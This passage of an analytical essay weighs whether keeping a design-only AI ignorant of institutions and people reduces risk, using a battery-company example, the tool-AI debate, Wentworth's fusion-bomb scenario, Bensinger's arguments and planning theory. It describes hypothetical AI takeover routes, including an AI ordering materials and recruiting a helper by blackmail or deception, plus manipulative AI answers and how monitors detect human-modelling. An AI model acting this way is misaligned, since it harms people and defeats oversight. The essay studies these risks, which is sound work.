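An agent has the same first step, but its second step is to carry out the action. Karnofsky argues that programmers can usually separate the steps, and that a program built this way has no reason to trick anyone because neither step is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. If it needs more data, it can report what to collect and why.

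The picture comes from an earlier email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute. In Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), Karnofsky adds that the user can impose further constraints and the system will revise its instructions. At the battery company, for example, the fire engineer could rule out a solvent, and the system would produce another design without learning why.

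Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He thinks the proposal sounds safe mainly because it is stated in English. Karnofsky had also sketched it as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best. Yudkowsky points out that the sketch leaves four hard components unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, searching for a good plan without trying every possibility, and explaining the result. An agent would need much of the same machinery, so he concludes, "The insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides."

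The search is harder than it looks. Yudkowsky notes that after proving that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves, researchers took another 15 years to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. A planner that improves on human solutions to such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. It would also settle for good answers instead of perfect ones, and which good answer it found would depend on details of the search that nobody chose for their effects.

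Requiring explanations causes a different problem. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein cures cancer, people cannot check by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted. Developers might therefore require plans that people can understand. But a system that selects explanations by their predicted effect on the reader has to model the reader, and it may find explanations with effects that nobody wanted. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

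One can reply that many useful tools never model their users. Google Maps does not predict whether a driver will trust the route, and a chess program can find a strong move without information about who will play it. The protein models described above use biological sequences, and researchers test the models' proposals in the laboratory. An experiment can often replace the explanation that Yudkowsky thinks people would need.

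Yudkowsky was discussing systems that can work out how to do almost anything, so the success of narrow tools does not refute him. Their success does show that a system can be very useful for design without having all four of his components at a superhuman level. Karnofsky's argument is strongest for this kind of system and weaker for a general planner that has to interpret vague requests and persuade people that its answers are right.

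The exchange deals mostly with users and less with institutions. In Karnofsky's program, institutions matter only if the outcome the system scores depends on them. The system can predict the cell's capacity after twenty years from electrochemistry, but if the outcome is a working battery in Brooklyn by next summer, every prediction has to account for the fire department. The company can avoid much of this problem by asking only for a cell that keeps its capacity, but then it has to do the rest of the planning itself.

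Google Maps is an awkward example for supporters of the exclusion because it would be useless if it ignored one-way streets and closed roads, which are institutional facts. It also uses traffic forecasts. It is a good precedent for a tool that has a lot of information about rules and very little about the person using it.

Some of the dangers raised in the debate also require the AI to have only a model of the user. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests that a system that only answers questions might manipulate people into asking easy and useless ones. An AI that designs batteries could do this by discouraging the company from making difficult demands, even if it knew nothing about fire codes.

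### Turning wishes into specifications

Asking for a narrower outcome requires somebody to define it. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant count this among the main difficulties with their own proposal to avoid human models. People, or other systems that do not model people, would have to specify each useful task completely, in terms that make sense without reference to human wishes. Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit specifications are fragile because they usually leave out something people care about. This is one reason researchers often prefer to give a machine a vague instruction and let it work out what they mean.

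In the leaking battery case, nobody at the company wrote that the battery must not slowly poison the staff. A system without a reasonable model of humans could correctly predict the gas and still treat it as irrelevant, while a system with one might have added the requirement or at least asked about it.

Even careful people find it hard to write a long specification without leaving something out. Suppose a company cares about 200 properties of a battery, and its engineers have a 99% chance of remembering each one. If the omissions are independent, the engineers will list all 200 only about 13% of the time. With an ordinary battery, most omissions would be harmless because an experienced designer would fill them in from habit. A powerful search over unfamiliar chemistries is more likely to find a design that does badly on a property nobody mentioned.

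Drexler's chat-and-sketch bot would help here, since it is allowed to use information about what users want. But it has to ask the right questions, and those may depend on a side reaction in an electrolyte that the design generators have not yet proposed. The component that predicts the gas and the component that models people's aversion to being poisoned would have to exchange enough information for the system to detect the problem. A general check for toxic emissions would catch this case, if someone thought to include it.

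Knowing the institutions helps a designer because their codes record many of the things that earlier designers forgot. FDNY warns that malfunctioning batteries can release flammable gases that build up inside their enclosures. It requires gas detection, explosion protection and an exhaust system for firefighters, although it may waive some of these if tests show that a battery does not need them. These rules concern flammable gas and might not catch a slow toxic leak, but a designer who had read them would have good reason to ask what else the cell gives off. Keeping the fire code from the AI removes an easy source of design requirements along with the information about officials.

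This is a strong argument for giving the system the technical content of codes, but it does not show that the system needs to know how a particular examiner thinks. The company could preserve most of the benefit by keeping the list of hazards and removing the names of offices and the procedures for appeals.

### Overseeing a system that knows little about people

Ignorance of people can also make a system harder to oversee. Developers can train a system on its results, for example by rewarding battery designs that last longer in simulation. They can also train it on its reasoning, by having engineers mark the steps they consider sound. The engineers' feedback reveals a lot about them, so a system that learns from it will probably learn something about people.

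A strict ban on human models would therefore push developers towards training on results alone. The system might then need an enormous amount of trial and error to discover how to reason. It could arrive at methods that work well but that people find alien, and its developers would have given up one of the main ways of correcting those methods.

However, other researchers think the ban makes oversight easier. If a system is only supposed to model physics, any sign that it is modelling people is a warning. If it is allowed to model people, a monitor has to distinguish honest uses of that model from manipulative ones, which is probably much harder. This advantage is separate from the independence of audits discussed earlier, because it concerns what a monitor can see inside the system.

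The balance depends on the task and on how capable the system is. Feedback on reasoning would add a lot of information about people to a system that does physics, but very little to one that writes advertisements, because advertising is already about people. A very powerful system with goals of its own might start learning about people in order to get resources. It would then no longer be ignorant of them, and its developers would not have corrected its reasoning through training.

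The main lesson for the battery company is that the exclusion should not cover everything about people. Engineers can correct the system's reasoning about heat and ageing without telling it about permits. The system would learn something about how engineers judge a design, which carries some risk, but it would not need the fire department's procedures or the names of suppliers. The harm to oversight is therefore a reason to allow some human models, but it gives little support to the claim that the system needs institutional facts.

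### Sticky information

So far the argument has assumed that the company knows which facts the designer needs. The economist Eric von Hippel studied what happens when such facts are hard to identify or expensive to pass on. His 1994 paper, *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use.

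Information is sticky when it is tacit, when there is a very large amount of it, or when the recipient lacks the background to use it. One scientist quoted in the paper describes how hard it is to copy a gravitational-wave detector. The crucial detail might be how the builder glued the sensors, and the builder might forget to mention that the technician always put a copy of *Physical Review* on top of them as a weight.

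Transferring know-how can be expensive. Von Hippel cites a study by David Teece of 26 international technology transfers, in which passing on and absorbing know-how accounted for 2% to 59% of project costs, with an average of 19%. These figures exclude knowledge contained in blueprints and equipment. The transfers took place between human organisations before 1977, so the figures do not predict the cost of briefing an AI.

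Von Hippel describes four ways in which people respond to sticky information. Each has an equivalent for a design-only system.

| Response | Example | With a design-only system |
|---|---|---|
| Move the work to the information | Local research stations and seed companies developed hybrid corn for their own soil and climate | The company gives the system its permit and supplier files, or its own engineers do the design |
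| Send the work back and forth | A Danish bakery sent a British retailer five successive versions of a cake in three months | The system redesigns the cell after each refusal |
| Divide the work so that little information has to cross | One firm designs an aircraft's body and another its engine | The system handles the chemistry and people handle the permits |
| Make the information easier to transfer | Chip manufacturers built the limits of their factories into design software | Someone adds the fire code to the design tool as distances and quantities |

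The theory predicts strong pressure to move the design work to where the information is. A company can run a copy of a design system almost anywhere, but it cannot easily write down everything its purchasing staff know. The easiest solution will often be to connect the system to the company's files and let it work there. An AI can read a fire code in seconds, so published rules are not naturally sticky for it. The exclusion deliberately makes them sticky, which creates extra work for the company.

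In a later paper, *Economics of Product Development by Users*, von Hippel notes a reason to bring problems to specialists instead, which is that they get better at a type of problem by solving many examples of it. But he argues that the costs of transferring local information and of getting someone else to act in your interest tend to shift the work back to users. A company might put up with a lot of inconvenience to use a design-only system that was far better at electrochemistry than anyone else, but it would have little reason to if an unrestricted system were nearly as good.

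When the exclusion holds, the work should move back and forth. In a study of 27 failures in machines that assemble circuit boards, von Hippel and Marcie Tyre found that the investigation moved between the factory and the development laboratory about twice per problem on average, and up to seven times. No single fact was very hard to send to the laboratory, but nobody knew which facts mattered until someone had investigated at the factory.

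The same difficulty applies to the battery. Suppose each round of redesign costs c, the project needs k rounds, and sharing all the relevant local information at the start would cost T. Repeated redesign is cheaper if kc is less than T. For the engineers in the study, a round meant a drive of two or three hours. For a new battery, it could mean building different cells and repeating a full-scale fire test, so even two rounds might be expensive. Under the exclusion, the company has to pay for the extra rounds even when sharing the information would be cheaper.

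Going back and forth also works only if the messages are simpler than the knowledge behind them. In von Hippel's example, an artist orders a particular shade of green from a paint manufacturer. The manufacturer doesn't need to understand the painting to supply it, and the artist doesn't need to understand the chemistry to use it. A message like "Keep the racks three feet apart" works the same way, but "The examiner is uneasy about this solvent" is too vague to design from.

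Dividing the work is easier if the boundary falls in the right place. Von Hippel contrasts the usual division of an aircraft into body and engine with an absurd one, in which one firm designs the front half of both and another designs the back half, so that almost every decision about the front forces a change at the back. For an ordinary lithium-ion battery, separating chemistry from permits is probably closer to the sensible division, since the codes are familiar and engineers can state most of the limits in advance. For a new chemistry in New York, it starts to resemble the absurd one, because the fire department's judgement and the choice of electrolyte depend on each other.

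The chip industry offers the most promising model for leaving institutional knowledge out of a design-only AI. Manufacturers used to design custom chips for their customers and exchange expensive prototypes with them. They later gave customers software with the factory's limits built in, so customers could design and simulate chips without learning how the factory worked. A similar tool could apply fire codes by rejecting a layout and reporting only the physical limit it breaks.

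But von Hippel also explains why manufacturers were willing to pay for that software. Every customer needed the same information about the factory, so a manufacturer could spread the cost over many designs. Many battery projects likewise need the same spacing rules, so someone will probably find it worthwhile to encode them. An examiner's objection to one unfamiliar solvent, however, may matter to only one project. Nobody has much reason to build software for that, so the company's engineers will have to work out what the objection means for the next design.

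## The case that dangerous designs work without knowing the institutions

Extra rounds of redesign would be worth accepting if the exclusion prevented the worst outcomes. A thought experiment by John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, suggests that it might not, although he was writing about tool AI in general. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, someone asks GPT-N, an imaginary successor to today's language models, for a cheap and simple fusion generator they can build in a garage to power their house. The design works as intended. The inventor shares the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power.

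But the inventor never asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but it didn't mention this because the request was for a generator. Once the design is in wide use, somebody eventually works out how to convert it, and from then on anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage.

### What GPT-N had to know

The story has six steps:

1. A user asks for a generator.
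2. GPT-N produces a design.
3. The user buys the parts and builds it.
4. The user publishes the plans.
5. Other people buy parts and build copies.
6. One of them realises that the design can become a bomb.

GPT-N contributes only the design, which requires knowledge of physics, engineering and roughly what an amateur can make with garage tools. The user could supply the last of these as a list of parts and prices. GPT-N does not need to know who sells the parts. If the law requires a licence for a fusion device, the user either applies for one or ignores the law. A licensing official might ask the question the user didn't, but that depends on what the official knows about physics, not on whether GPT-N knows the licensing rules.

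The company with the leaking battery could recall its cells, but nobody can undo the publication of a dangerous design. Some people hope to make AI safer by allowing it only actions that people can undo. Wentworth replies that nobody can take back information once others have it, and that an AI that shares no information can do very little.

Once the plans are public, someone is likely to ask the question the inventor missed. Suppose one builder in 100,000 would think to ask about bombs. The inventor almost certainly won't, so the plans go online. About ten of the first million people who build the generator will ask, and by then the answer is useful mainly to someone who wants a bomb.

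### Leaving safety to the user

Wentworth argues that tool AI, the kind of system Karnofsky defended, is like a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. With a saw, that is usually good enough, because anyone can see what the blade does. But people want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, where they are least likely to know what could go wrong. Wentworth compares them to a two-year-old playing on a table saw.

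Some saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin. Wentworth wants something similar from AI, so that its designers ask the safety questions once instead of leaving every user to ask them every time. He also thinks an AI needs its own model of what people want, and that this need grows as the problems it can solve become more complicated.

This recommendation conflicts with part of the exclusion. GPT-N can work out from physics alone whether the generator can explode, but it needs some knowledge of people to predict that the user would want to be told, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather leave that knowledge out. One reader of *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* proposes a system that helps only when it believes that the user wants the result and understands its consequences. That system would need an even better model of the user.

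Developers could avoid the conflict more crudely by attaching a fixed list of physical questions to every request, including whether the object can release its energy all at once. Answering them would reveal that the bomb is dangerous without giving the system any information about people or permits, but the list would cover only the dangers the developers had thought of.

### Replies to the scenario

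Some readers object that nothing in the story is misaligned, because GPT-N does what its user wants. It delivers a working generator and doesn't try to take over the power grid. They see the scenario as misuse of a dangerous technology, so the remedies would include keeping the model's weights private and controlling what a released model can do.

That description fits the person who makes the bomb, but the inventor isn't misusing anything. Wentworth points out that restricting access to the AI is necessary but not enough, because a small group of well-meaning users could also forget to ask about the danger. Controlling publication would work better, if somebody recognises the danger before the plans go out. Whether or not the case is called misuse, leaving knowledge of institutions out of GPT-N wouldn't stop the careless inventor or the bomb-maker, since neither needs GPT-N to have it.

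Another reader finds Wentworth's conclusion too obvious to be worth stating. A knife is a tool, and nobody should give one to a baby. The usual claim for tool AI is more limited. Such a system does not optimise against its users, so one class of risk disappears. (The reader is not sure that this claim holds either.)

Wentworth answers with a story about an aeroplane, possibly the B-52, that had identical levers for the flaps and landing gear side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by accident. A little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem. The layout was bound to cause the mistake, even though nothing was optimising against the pilots.

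Critics of the comparison point out that pilots confuse levers that are close together, and that nobody knows whether the safe and dangerous uses of a powerful AI are close in that sense. In a more pessimistic version of the comparison, from the same discussion, the cockpit has so many switches and dials that nobody can test every combination. Somebody writes down a setting that extends the flaps, but the same setting also retracts the landing gear if one other switch is in the wrong position between four and five on a Thursday afternoon.

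The reply about tools is right, but it doesn't support the exclusion. If GPT-N is only a tool, it isn't trying to steer any institution, so the exclusion has no steering to prevent, and the world still gets the bomb.

Wentworth also compares safety to rolling dice. Designers roll once if they solve a safety problem themselves, but if they leave it to users, every use is another roll, and some will come out badly. The reader with the knife answers that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, because people learn how accidents happen and build tools to prevent them, such as debuggers for software. If the risk of each roll keeps shrinking fast enough, the total number of dangerous rolls stays limited no matter how long people keep rolling.

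Either of them could be right, depending on how quickly people learn. Let pᵢ be the chance that the i-th new design leads to a disaster. If these chances are independent, the probability of getting through n designs without one is:

P(no disaster) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the chance stays at 1%, this probability falls to about 37% after 100 designs and to less than 1% after 500. If the chance starts at 1% and shrinks by a fiftieth with each design, the probability levels off at about 61%.

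The reader gives no data on accident rates. The optimistic version also requires that people survive an accident to learn from it, and that what they learn applies to the next design. These conditions may not hold for the garage fusion generator. Lessons from battery fires will help much more with the next battery than with the first fusion generator built in a garage.

The most practical objection is that a design isn't enough, because a bomb-maker also has to obtain materials and hide the work. One reader notes that governments already watch for unusually high electricity use, which could expose anyone trying to start a fusion reaction at home. The reader also mentions a truck driver who built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources. Another reader replies that the copy apparently had no uranium core and so was not a weapon. This correction strengthens the objection, because the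 truck driver had learned a great deal about the design and was still far from having a bomb.

Wentworth's premise partly avoids the objection. His generator uses parts that people can get for a garage project, so if the same parts make the bomb, honest customers already have them. That is a large assumption, and the reader who raised the objection calls the premise far from reality. If the dangerous version needs something extra that governments control, the objection still applies, and excluding knowledge of institutions might even help a little, because a system with no information about suppliers or export controls can't advise a bomb-maker on either. The bomb-maker could still look for that advice elsewhere.

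### Whether the AI matters to the story

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, had thought the scenario was about the danger of delegating design work to an AI. He later asked Wentworth whether the AI mattered at all, since a person who designed the same generator after years of work would leave the world in the same position. Wentworth largely agreed.

Byrnes thinks this makes the problem more ordinary. Inventors could take compulsory courses on unforeseen consequences, and companies could use structured interviews and red teams, which look for ways a product could cause harm. He doubts that anyone can solve the problem completely, because an AI can overlook things too. Wentworth's main concern is that the ability to notice subtle problems has to grow along with the ability to design. If an AI can design machines that people cannot understand, people will need equally capable help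 to judge the machines' dangers.

If the story works just as well with a human inventor, excluding knowledge of institutions probably would not change the ending. The inventor would publish the same plans whether they knew every supplier in the country or none.

An AI could be worse than a human inventor in one way. A reader supposes that 99% of the people who could invent such a generator would see the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1% would write an article explaining how to build it. A language model that learns only by predicting text learns nothing from the 99%, because they wrote no articles. When somebody asks it for instructions, it imitates the careless 1% and answers every time, though only one in a hundred human inventors would have published. Developers now also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a request for a power generator does not look dangerous.

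The same reader doubts that a text predictor could design a working fusion reactor, because it has only read that nobody has built one that produces net power. The reader thinks it would be more likely to imitate science fiction or cranks. Someone else suggests labelling the training documents by year and subject, then asking for a peer-reviewed physics article from 2040. Whether or not that would work, the doubt is about GPT-N's physics, and learning about institutions would not make it better at fusion.

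### Ordering materials and recruiting a helper

In an older scenario, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI has goals of its own. It becomes able to design proteins that do particular jobs, orders materials from commercial laboratories, and gets someone to combine them through payment, blackmail or deception. The result is a primitive molecular machine that accepts further instructions and builds better machines, until the AI can manufacture almost anything very quickly. Yudkowsky imagines this taking about a week. He presents it as one route he happened to think of and expects that a much smarter system would find a better one.

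This AI has to deal with institutions, unlike GPT-N. The table compares Yudkowsky's version with one in which a design-only system works for an employer who trusts it and has asked for a programmable molecular machine.

| Step | If the system acts alone | If a trusting employer carries out the design |
|---|---|---|
| Design the molecules | It needs biochemistry | It needs the same biochemistry |
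| Order the materials | It needs to know who sells them and how to place an order (institutional knowledge) | Purchasing staff order them, as they would for any project |
| Combine the materials | It needs to find a helper and predict what will persuade them (institutional knowledge and a human model) | Technicians follow the written procedure because it is their job |
| Instruct the first machine | It needs physics and chemistry, and possibly the helper again | Technicians run the machine to see whether it works |
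| Build better machines | It needs physics and chemistry | The machine does this itself, or the employer asks for an improved version |

Almost all the institutional knowledge is needed for ordering and recruiting, and an employer would do both without prompting from the system. Researchers did something similar on a much smaller scale when they made and tested proteins that ESMFold2 designed. A protein that attaches to a target is very different from a machine that builds other machines, so this example supports only the point about who does the ordering.

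In the employer's version, the exclusion adds little to the design-only restriction. A system that can only output designs cannot write to a laboratory, even if it knows the address. Its ignorance would start to matter if it escaped that restriction or somebody gave it an email account. The exclusion would then be a useful second barrier, at least until the system looked up the missing information.

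The employer does have to want something close to the dangerous machine. If the battery company received a procedure for making molecular machines that build other machines, its engineers would ask what this had to do with batteries. To get the machine built, the system would have to disguise it as part of a battery cell and predict which disguise would satisfy the engineers. That would be harder without knowing how engineers judge designs.

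Yudkowsky also argues that blocking one route is not enough. He compares the AI to an intruder who combines small weaknesses in a computer system to gain full control, and tries another way in if one fails. He adds that once the AI can manufacture quickly, it doesn't need blackmail or economic pressure. If he is right, ignorance of institutions can hold the AI back only during the early steps.

### Danger in the plan itself

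Rob Bensinger makes a more general claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). He thinks the danger lies in any sequence of actions powerful enough to achieve a very difficult result, rather than in something murky about agents or self-awareness. He calls such a sequence a plan and counts writing text as an action, so his claim also covers a system that only writes.

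His example is a plan to invent a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. Imagine picking a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, when all you know about it is that it would succeed. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, for these reasons:

- Inventing the technology usually takes knowledge and capabilities that are also enough for many other dangerous things.
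- A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats, whatever its goal.
- Human bodies and the things that keep them alive are resources, and people are a threat because they could build a rival AI.

Bensinger does not assume that anyone wrote the plan with bad intentions, and he accepts that some plans for very hard goals are safe.

Drexler's argument that specific plans for acting on the outside world need contingent facts seems at first to offer a way out. Bensinger's random choice hides this requirement because he considers only plans that succeed, and those happen to contain the right names and addresses, or some way of finding them. A real system has to get that information from somewhere.

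However, a plan can leave people to find the facts later. In the earlier example of twenty choices, each among a thousand suppliers, listing the right suppliers takes about 200 bits. If a general instruction for finding a suitable supplier takes 100 bits, and the plan reuses it for every choice, the plan is about 100 bits shorter. If each extra bit halves a plan's chance of selection, the shorter plan is about 2^100 times as likely to be selected. A preference for short plans therefore favours plans with instructions for somebody to find the suppliers, and a system under the exclusion can write such plans.

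Bensinger's claim therefore holds even without names and addresses, but it is harder to defend when people carry out the plan. He imagines pressing a button that executes everything, whereas a design-only system's plan goes to engineers and purchasing staff, who would probably notice an instruction to buy up the world's lithium or sabotage a rival laboratory. The dangerous steps would have to either look acceptable to them, for which the system needs a model of people, or happen inside the object being built, for which it needs only physics. For example, a machine that copies itself can gather resources without going through the purchasing department.

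The size of the task also matters. Seizing resources might help someone emulate a brain, but it doesn't help with designing a battery cell whose only test is whether it keeps its capacity in a simulation. In online discussions, some defenders of AI for science suggest building on this difference by having the system optimise a fusion reactor for a simulated world. Developers would leave out any detailed account of people who might try to stop the construction, so the system would have no reason to plan against them.

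Critics answer that for many useful tasks, such as curing a type of cancer, developers only know how to define success by what happens to real patients.

Random choice is also a poor description of how developers produce AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one commenter suggests training is closer to a random choice among simple systems that do well on the training task. Bensinger concedes that random plans are not a good approximation of machine learning, but he thinks they are closer to what current methods will produce than the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses would be. He argues that ordinary plans seem safe to us because they are weak or because humans wrote them, and that neither will remain true of AI. His very high probability applies to plans chosen at random, and it is unclear how much of it carries over to a real model, because nobody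 has measured how many of a trained system's successful plans would be dangerous.

Bensinger also expects people to build general reasoners before they work out how to build narrow systems that can match human scientists across a whole field. If so, the most capable design systems will not be the easiest to keep ignorant of institutions. In the same essay for MIRI, he wrote that nobody yet knew how to inspect an AI that develops nanotechnology and verify that it cannot think about humans. Developers who could not do this would have to rely on auditing the curriculum, as Drexler proposes, and hope that the system had not inferred what they left out.

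### Three ways for a design to cause harm

The scenarios involve three kinds of danger, and ignorance of institutions affects each of them differently.

Withholding knowledge of institutions from the system cannot prevent a hazard that comes from the object itself, such as the leaking cell, because someone only has to build it. It may even make such accidents slightly more likely if the system is also denied knowledge of fire codes.

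Later misuse by others also requires someone to decide to do harm with a design that somebody else requested honestly. The fusion generator has an artefact hazard from the beginning because it can be converted into a bomb, but in Wentworth's story the harm happens only when someone does this. The exclusion can't stop a person who already has the plans and the parts. At most, it keeps the AI from giving advice on getting controlled materials.

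One way to tell whether a system is steering through institutions is to ask what it would do if officials started rejecting every battery with a certain solvent while the company's specification stayed the same. If it only solves the engineering problem, it would return the same cell as before, but if it is trying to get its designs adopted as widely as possible, it would return a different one, because officials would reject the old cell.

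A system with no information about those officials cannot detect that anything has changed, so it has to return the same cell in both cases. Ignorance of institutions can therefore block steering that depends on what particular officials or firms are doing. It is a weaker defence against steering that relies on facts about almost any official, such as a preference for designs that look familiar. A system might infer those facts from a few examples of approved designs, without learning which office approved them.

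## Whether others can complete a plan drawn up without local knowledge

The battery company's staff have to turn every line of the system's abstract plan into something a person can do. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that studies how programs find sequences of actions, have worked on a similar problem for decades. Many of their programs use hierarchical planning, in which they first solve a simplified version of a problem and then use the solution as an outline for the full version. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, analyse how much work this saves when some of the outlines can't be filled in.

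A common planning method simplifies a problem by ignoring some of the conditions an action requires. Installing the racks, for example, requires level ground and a fire permit. A planner that ignores the permit at first can outline a plan that puts the racks on any level ground, then deal with the permit when it fills in the outline. A system under the exclusion also plans without the permit, but it leaves people to fill in the outline.

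Leaving conditions out of a problem never rules out a workable plan. If the company can build a battery with all the right permits, the same plan without the permit steps solves the simplified problem. But the simplified problem also has solutions that nobody can complete, such as a cell whose electrolyte no city will approve.

A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the full problem has a solution, a planner can complete every abstract solution without revising it. If the property held for batteries, the company could be sure that its staff could get any physically sound cell supplied, approved and insured. It does not hold in general, because New York can reject a product for its chemistry. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) says the property "can rarely be guaranteed in actual planning domains", so there is usually some chance that people will be unable to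 complete a plan.

### When completion is only probable

Bacchus and Yang represent the search as a tree. The vaguest outline is at the top, each outline has B more detailed versions on the level below, and the bottom level contains finished plans. At every level, an outline has probability p of leading to a workable version on the next level down. They calculate the average work needed to find a finished plan, assuming one exists.

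| Value of p | What happens to outlines that lead nowhere | Average work |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | There are none | Grows in proportion to the length of the finished plan |
| Below 1/B | Most fail after a few levels | Grows in the same proportion |
| Between 1/B and 1 | They can look promising for many levels | Increases by a further factor, roughly (pB)^n for n levels |

These results apply when longer plans have more levels. Without any outline, the work of searching grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

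If each outline has ten versions, 1/B is 10%. With p at 5%, an outline has on average half a workable version on the next level, so the planner soon runs out of versions to examine if the outline can't be completed. With p at 50%, it has on average five workable versions on the next level, 25 on the second and 125 on the third. The planner may have to examine most of them before it finds that none leads to a finished plan. Bacchus and Yang (1992) say in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* that abstraction saves a lot of work when p is very low or very high, but not necessarily in between. They don't expect the low range to matter much in practice, because most outlines have so many versions that p is rarely below 1/B.

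The battery company could run into either situation. If a city bans an electrolyte, the company finds out with one phone call and moves on. But a cell might pass its laboratory tests, and the company might find a supplier and an insurer, before the cell fails the full-scale fire test two years later. In Bacchus and Yang's analysis, the worst case is a problem that has no solution even though p is high, because the planner examines nearly every outline before giving up. A company could likewise spend years on a site where the city would never have allowed any battery.

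The order of the steps also matters. For a given set of probabilities, Bacchus and Yang find that the search usually takes less work if the least likely refinements come first. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of getting fire approval and a 90% chance of getting a supply contract, and each takes three months to attempt. If it starts with fire approval, it spends an average of 4.5 months before it has both or gives up, compared with 5.7 months if it starts with the contract. This supports the advice to consult the local fire official during the initial design stages.

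The analysis also assumes that the planner can fill each gap in an outline separately. If ten actions are possible at each step and each gap takes two actions, filling three separate gaps takes about 300 attempts (3 × 10²). If the gaps affect each other and the planner has to fill them together, it takes up to a million (10⁶). For example, insurance, the site permit and the grid connection may each be easy to arrange separately, but if the insurer wants wider spacing, the plot is too small for it and the utility has already approved the wiring diagram, the staff have to solve all three problems at once.

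### Building outlines that people can always complete

Someone who knows the details can sometimes write the outline's basic steps so that the outline can definitely be completed. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) does this formally, using an abstract and a detailed description of the same agent and a mapping that translates each abstract action into a small program of detailed actions. The abstraction is called sound if the two descriptions correspond in a precise sense. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) states that, with a sound abstraction, if the abstract description implies that a sequence of actions will reach a goal, the detailed description implies that at least one way of carrying out the sequence will reach it too.

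Whoever checks that an abstraction is sound needs the detailed description, which for a battery includes the fire code, but the design-only system doesn't need it. A fire engineer could define an abstract action called "add a group of racks" and allow it only if the group holds at most 50 kilowatt-hours and stands at least three feet from the next one. Every layout the system made from this action would then comply with the spacing rule, even if the system had no information about fire codes.

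The guarantee covers only what the engineer described. For a new electrolyte, the detailed description would have to include how an examiner will judge it, which nobody knows in advance. So the method works best for rules that are already written down, which are also the easiest for people to apply by hand.

Developers could also give the engineer's job to a general language model that has read the codes. It would write the abstract actions, and a system under the exclusion would plan with them. The general model would then have the institutional knowledge and some influence over the design, since it could rule out certain layouts by defining the actions narrowly. The exclusion wouldn't apply to this model, so the company would need some other reason to trust it.

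### One good completion is enough for success but not for safety

Most abstract steps leave the executor a choice. "Enclose the racks against the weather" could mean a ventilated cabinet, a sealed container or a room in a building. Planning researchers using a method called angelic semantics define such a step as the set of all situations the executor could bring about by carrying it out. The method is "angelic" because it assumes the executor will choose in the plan's favour.

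Working out this set exactly is often impractical, so planners use two approximations. An optimistic description includes everything the step can achieve, and possibly some things it cannot. A pessimistic description includes only what the step can certainly achieve. If the goal is out of reach on the optimistic description, the planner can discard the plan without working out any details. If the goal is within reach on the pessimistic one, the planner can commit to the plan and be sure that it can be completed.

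Without local knowledge, the system could write an optimistic description of "obtain fire approval", in which the official might approve any design. It could not write a useful pessimistic description, because it would not know which designs the official is certain to approve. A planner using angelic semantics can therefore guarantee completion only if it has that information or gets it from someone else.

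An asymmetry between success and safety follows from the definition, although this is an inference and the definition itself concerns only success. Let R be the set of all results that people could reach by completing a plan in the ways open to them:

- The plan can succeed if at least one result in R achieves the goal.
- The plan is safe only if no result in R is harmful.

Suppose a battery plan uses a cell that gives off a little flammable gas but doesn't specify the enclosure. In a ventilated cabinet the gas disperses harmlessly, but in a sealed container it builds up and can explode. A company that chooses the cabinet gets a working battery, which shows that the plan can succeed. The plan is still unsafe, because another company could follow it exactly and choose the container.

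The number of ways to complete a plan grows quickly with the number of steps. A plan with ten steps and five ways of carrying out each can be completed in almost ten million ways, and a successful project tests only one of them. As with Wentworth's dice, every new buyer adds another chance of a dangerous completion.

The asymmetry remains even with stronger guarantees of success. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) deals with actions whose outcomes the agent does not fully control, such as driving to a place and trying to fix a fault. A strong plan reaches its goal however those outcomes turn out. Under suitable conditions, an agent with a strong plan at the abstract level also has a detailed strategy that carries it out. This guarantees only that at least one such strategy exists, so it doesn't cover a company that carries out the same abstract plan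 in some other way.

Requiring every completion to be safe is arguably too strict, since almost any plan has a dangerous completion if people are foolish enough. Fire codes and professional habits rule out many of the worst completions, and New York already requires ventilation or explosion protection for many batteries. A sensible standard would count only the completions that people are reasonably likely to choose. But predicting those choices requires knowledge of people and institutions, so under the exclusion someone other than the AI has to predict them.

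The designer can also leave fewer choices open. If the plan requires a ventilated cabinet, nobody who follows it will use a sealed container. That makes the plan safer but harder to complete, because some sites have no room for cabinets. Requiring a cabinet also doesn't fix the cell that leaks toxic gas after six years, which is dangerous in any enclosure.

### Ten steps and five designs

Small chances of failure add up over a long plan. Suppose a battery project has ten steps and the staff have an independent 90% chance of completing each one. The chance that they complete all ten is:

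0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

So a plan whose every step looks easy would fail about two times in three.

The company can ask for more than one design. With five alternatives, each with an independent 35% chance, the chance that the staff can complete at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.35)^5 ≈ 0.88

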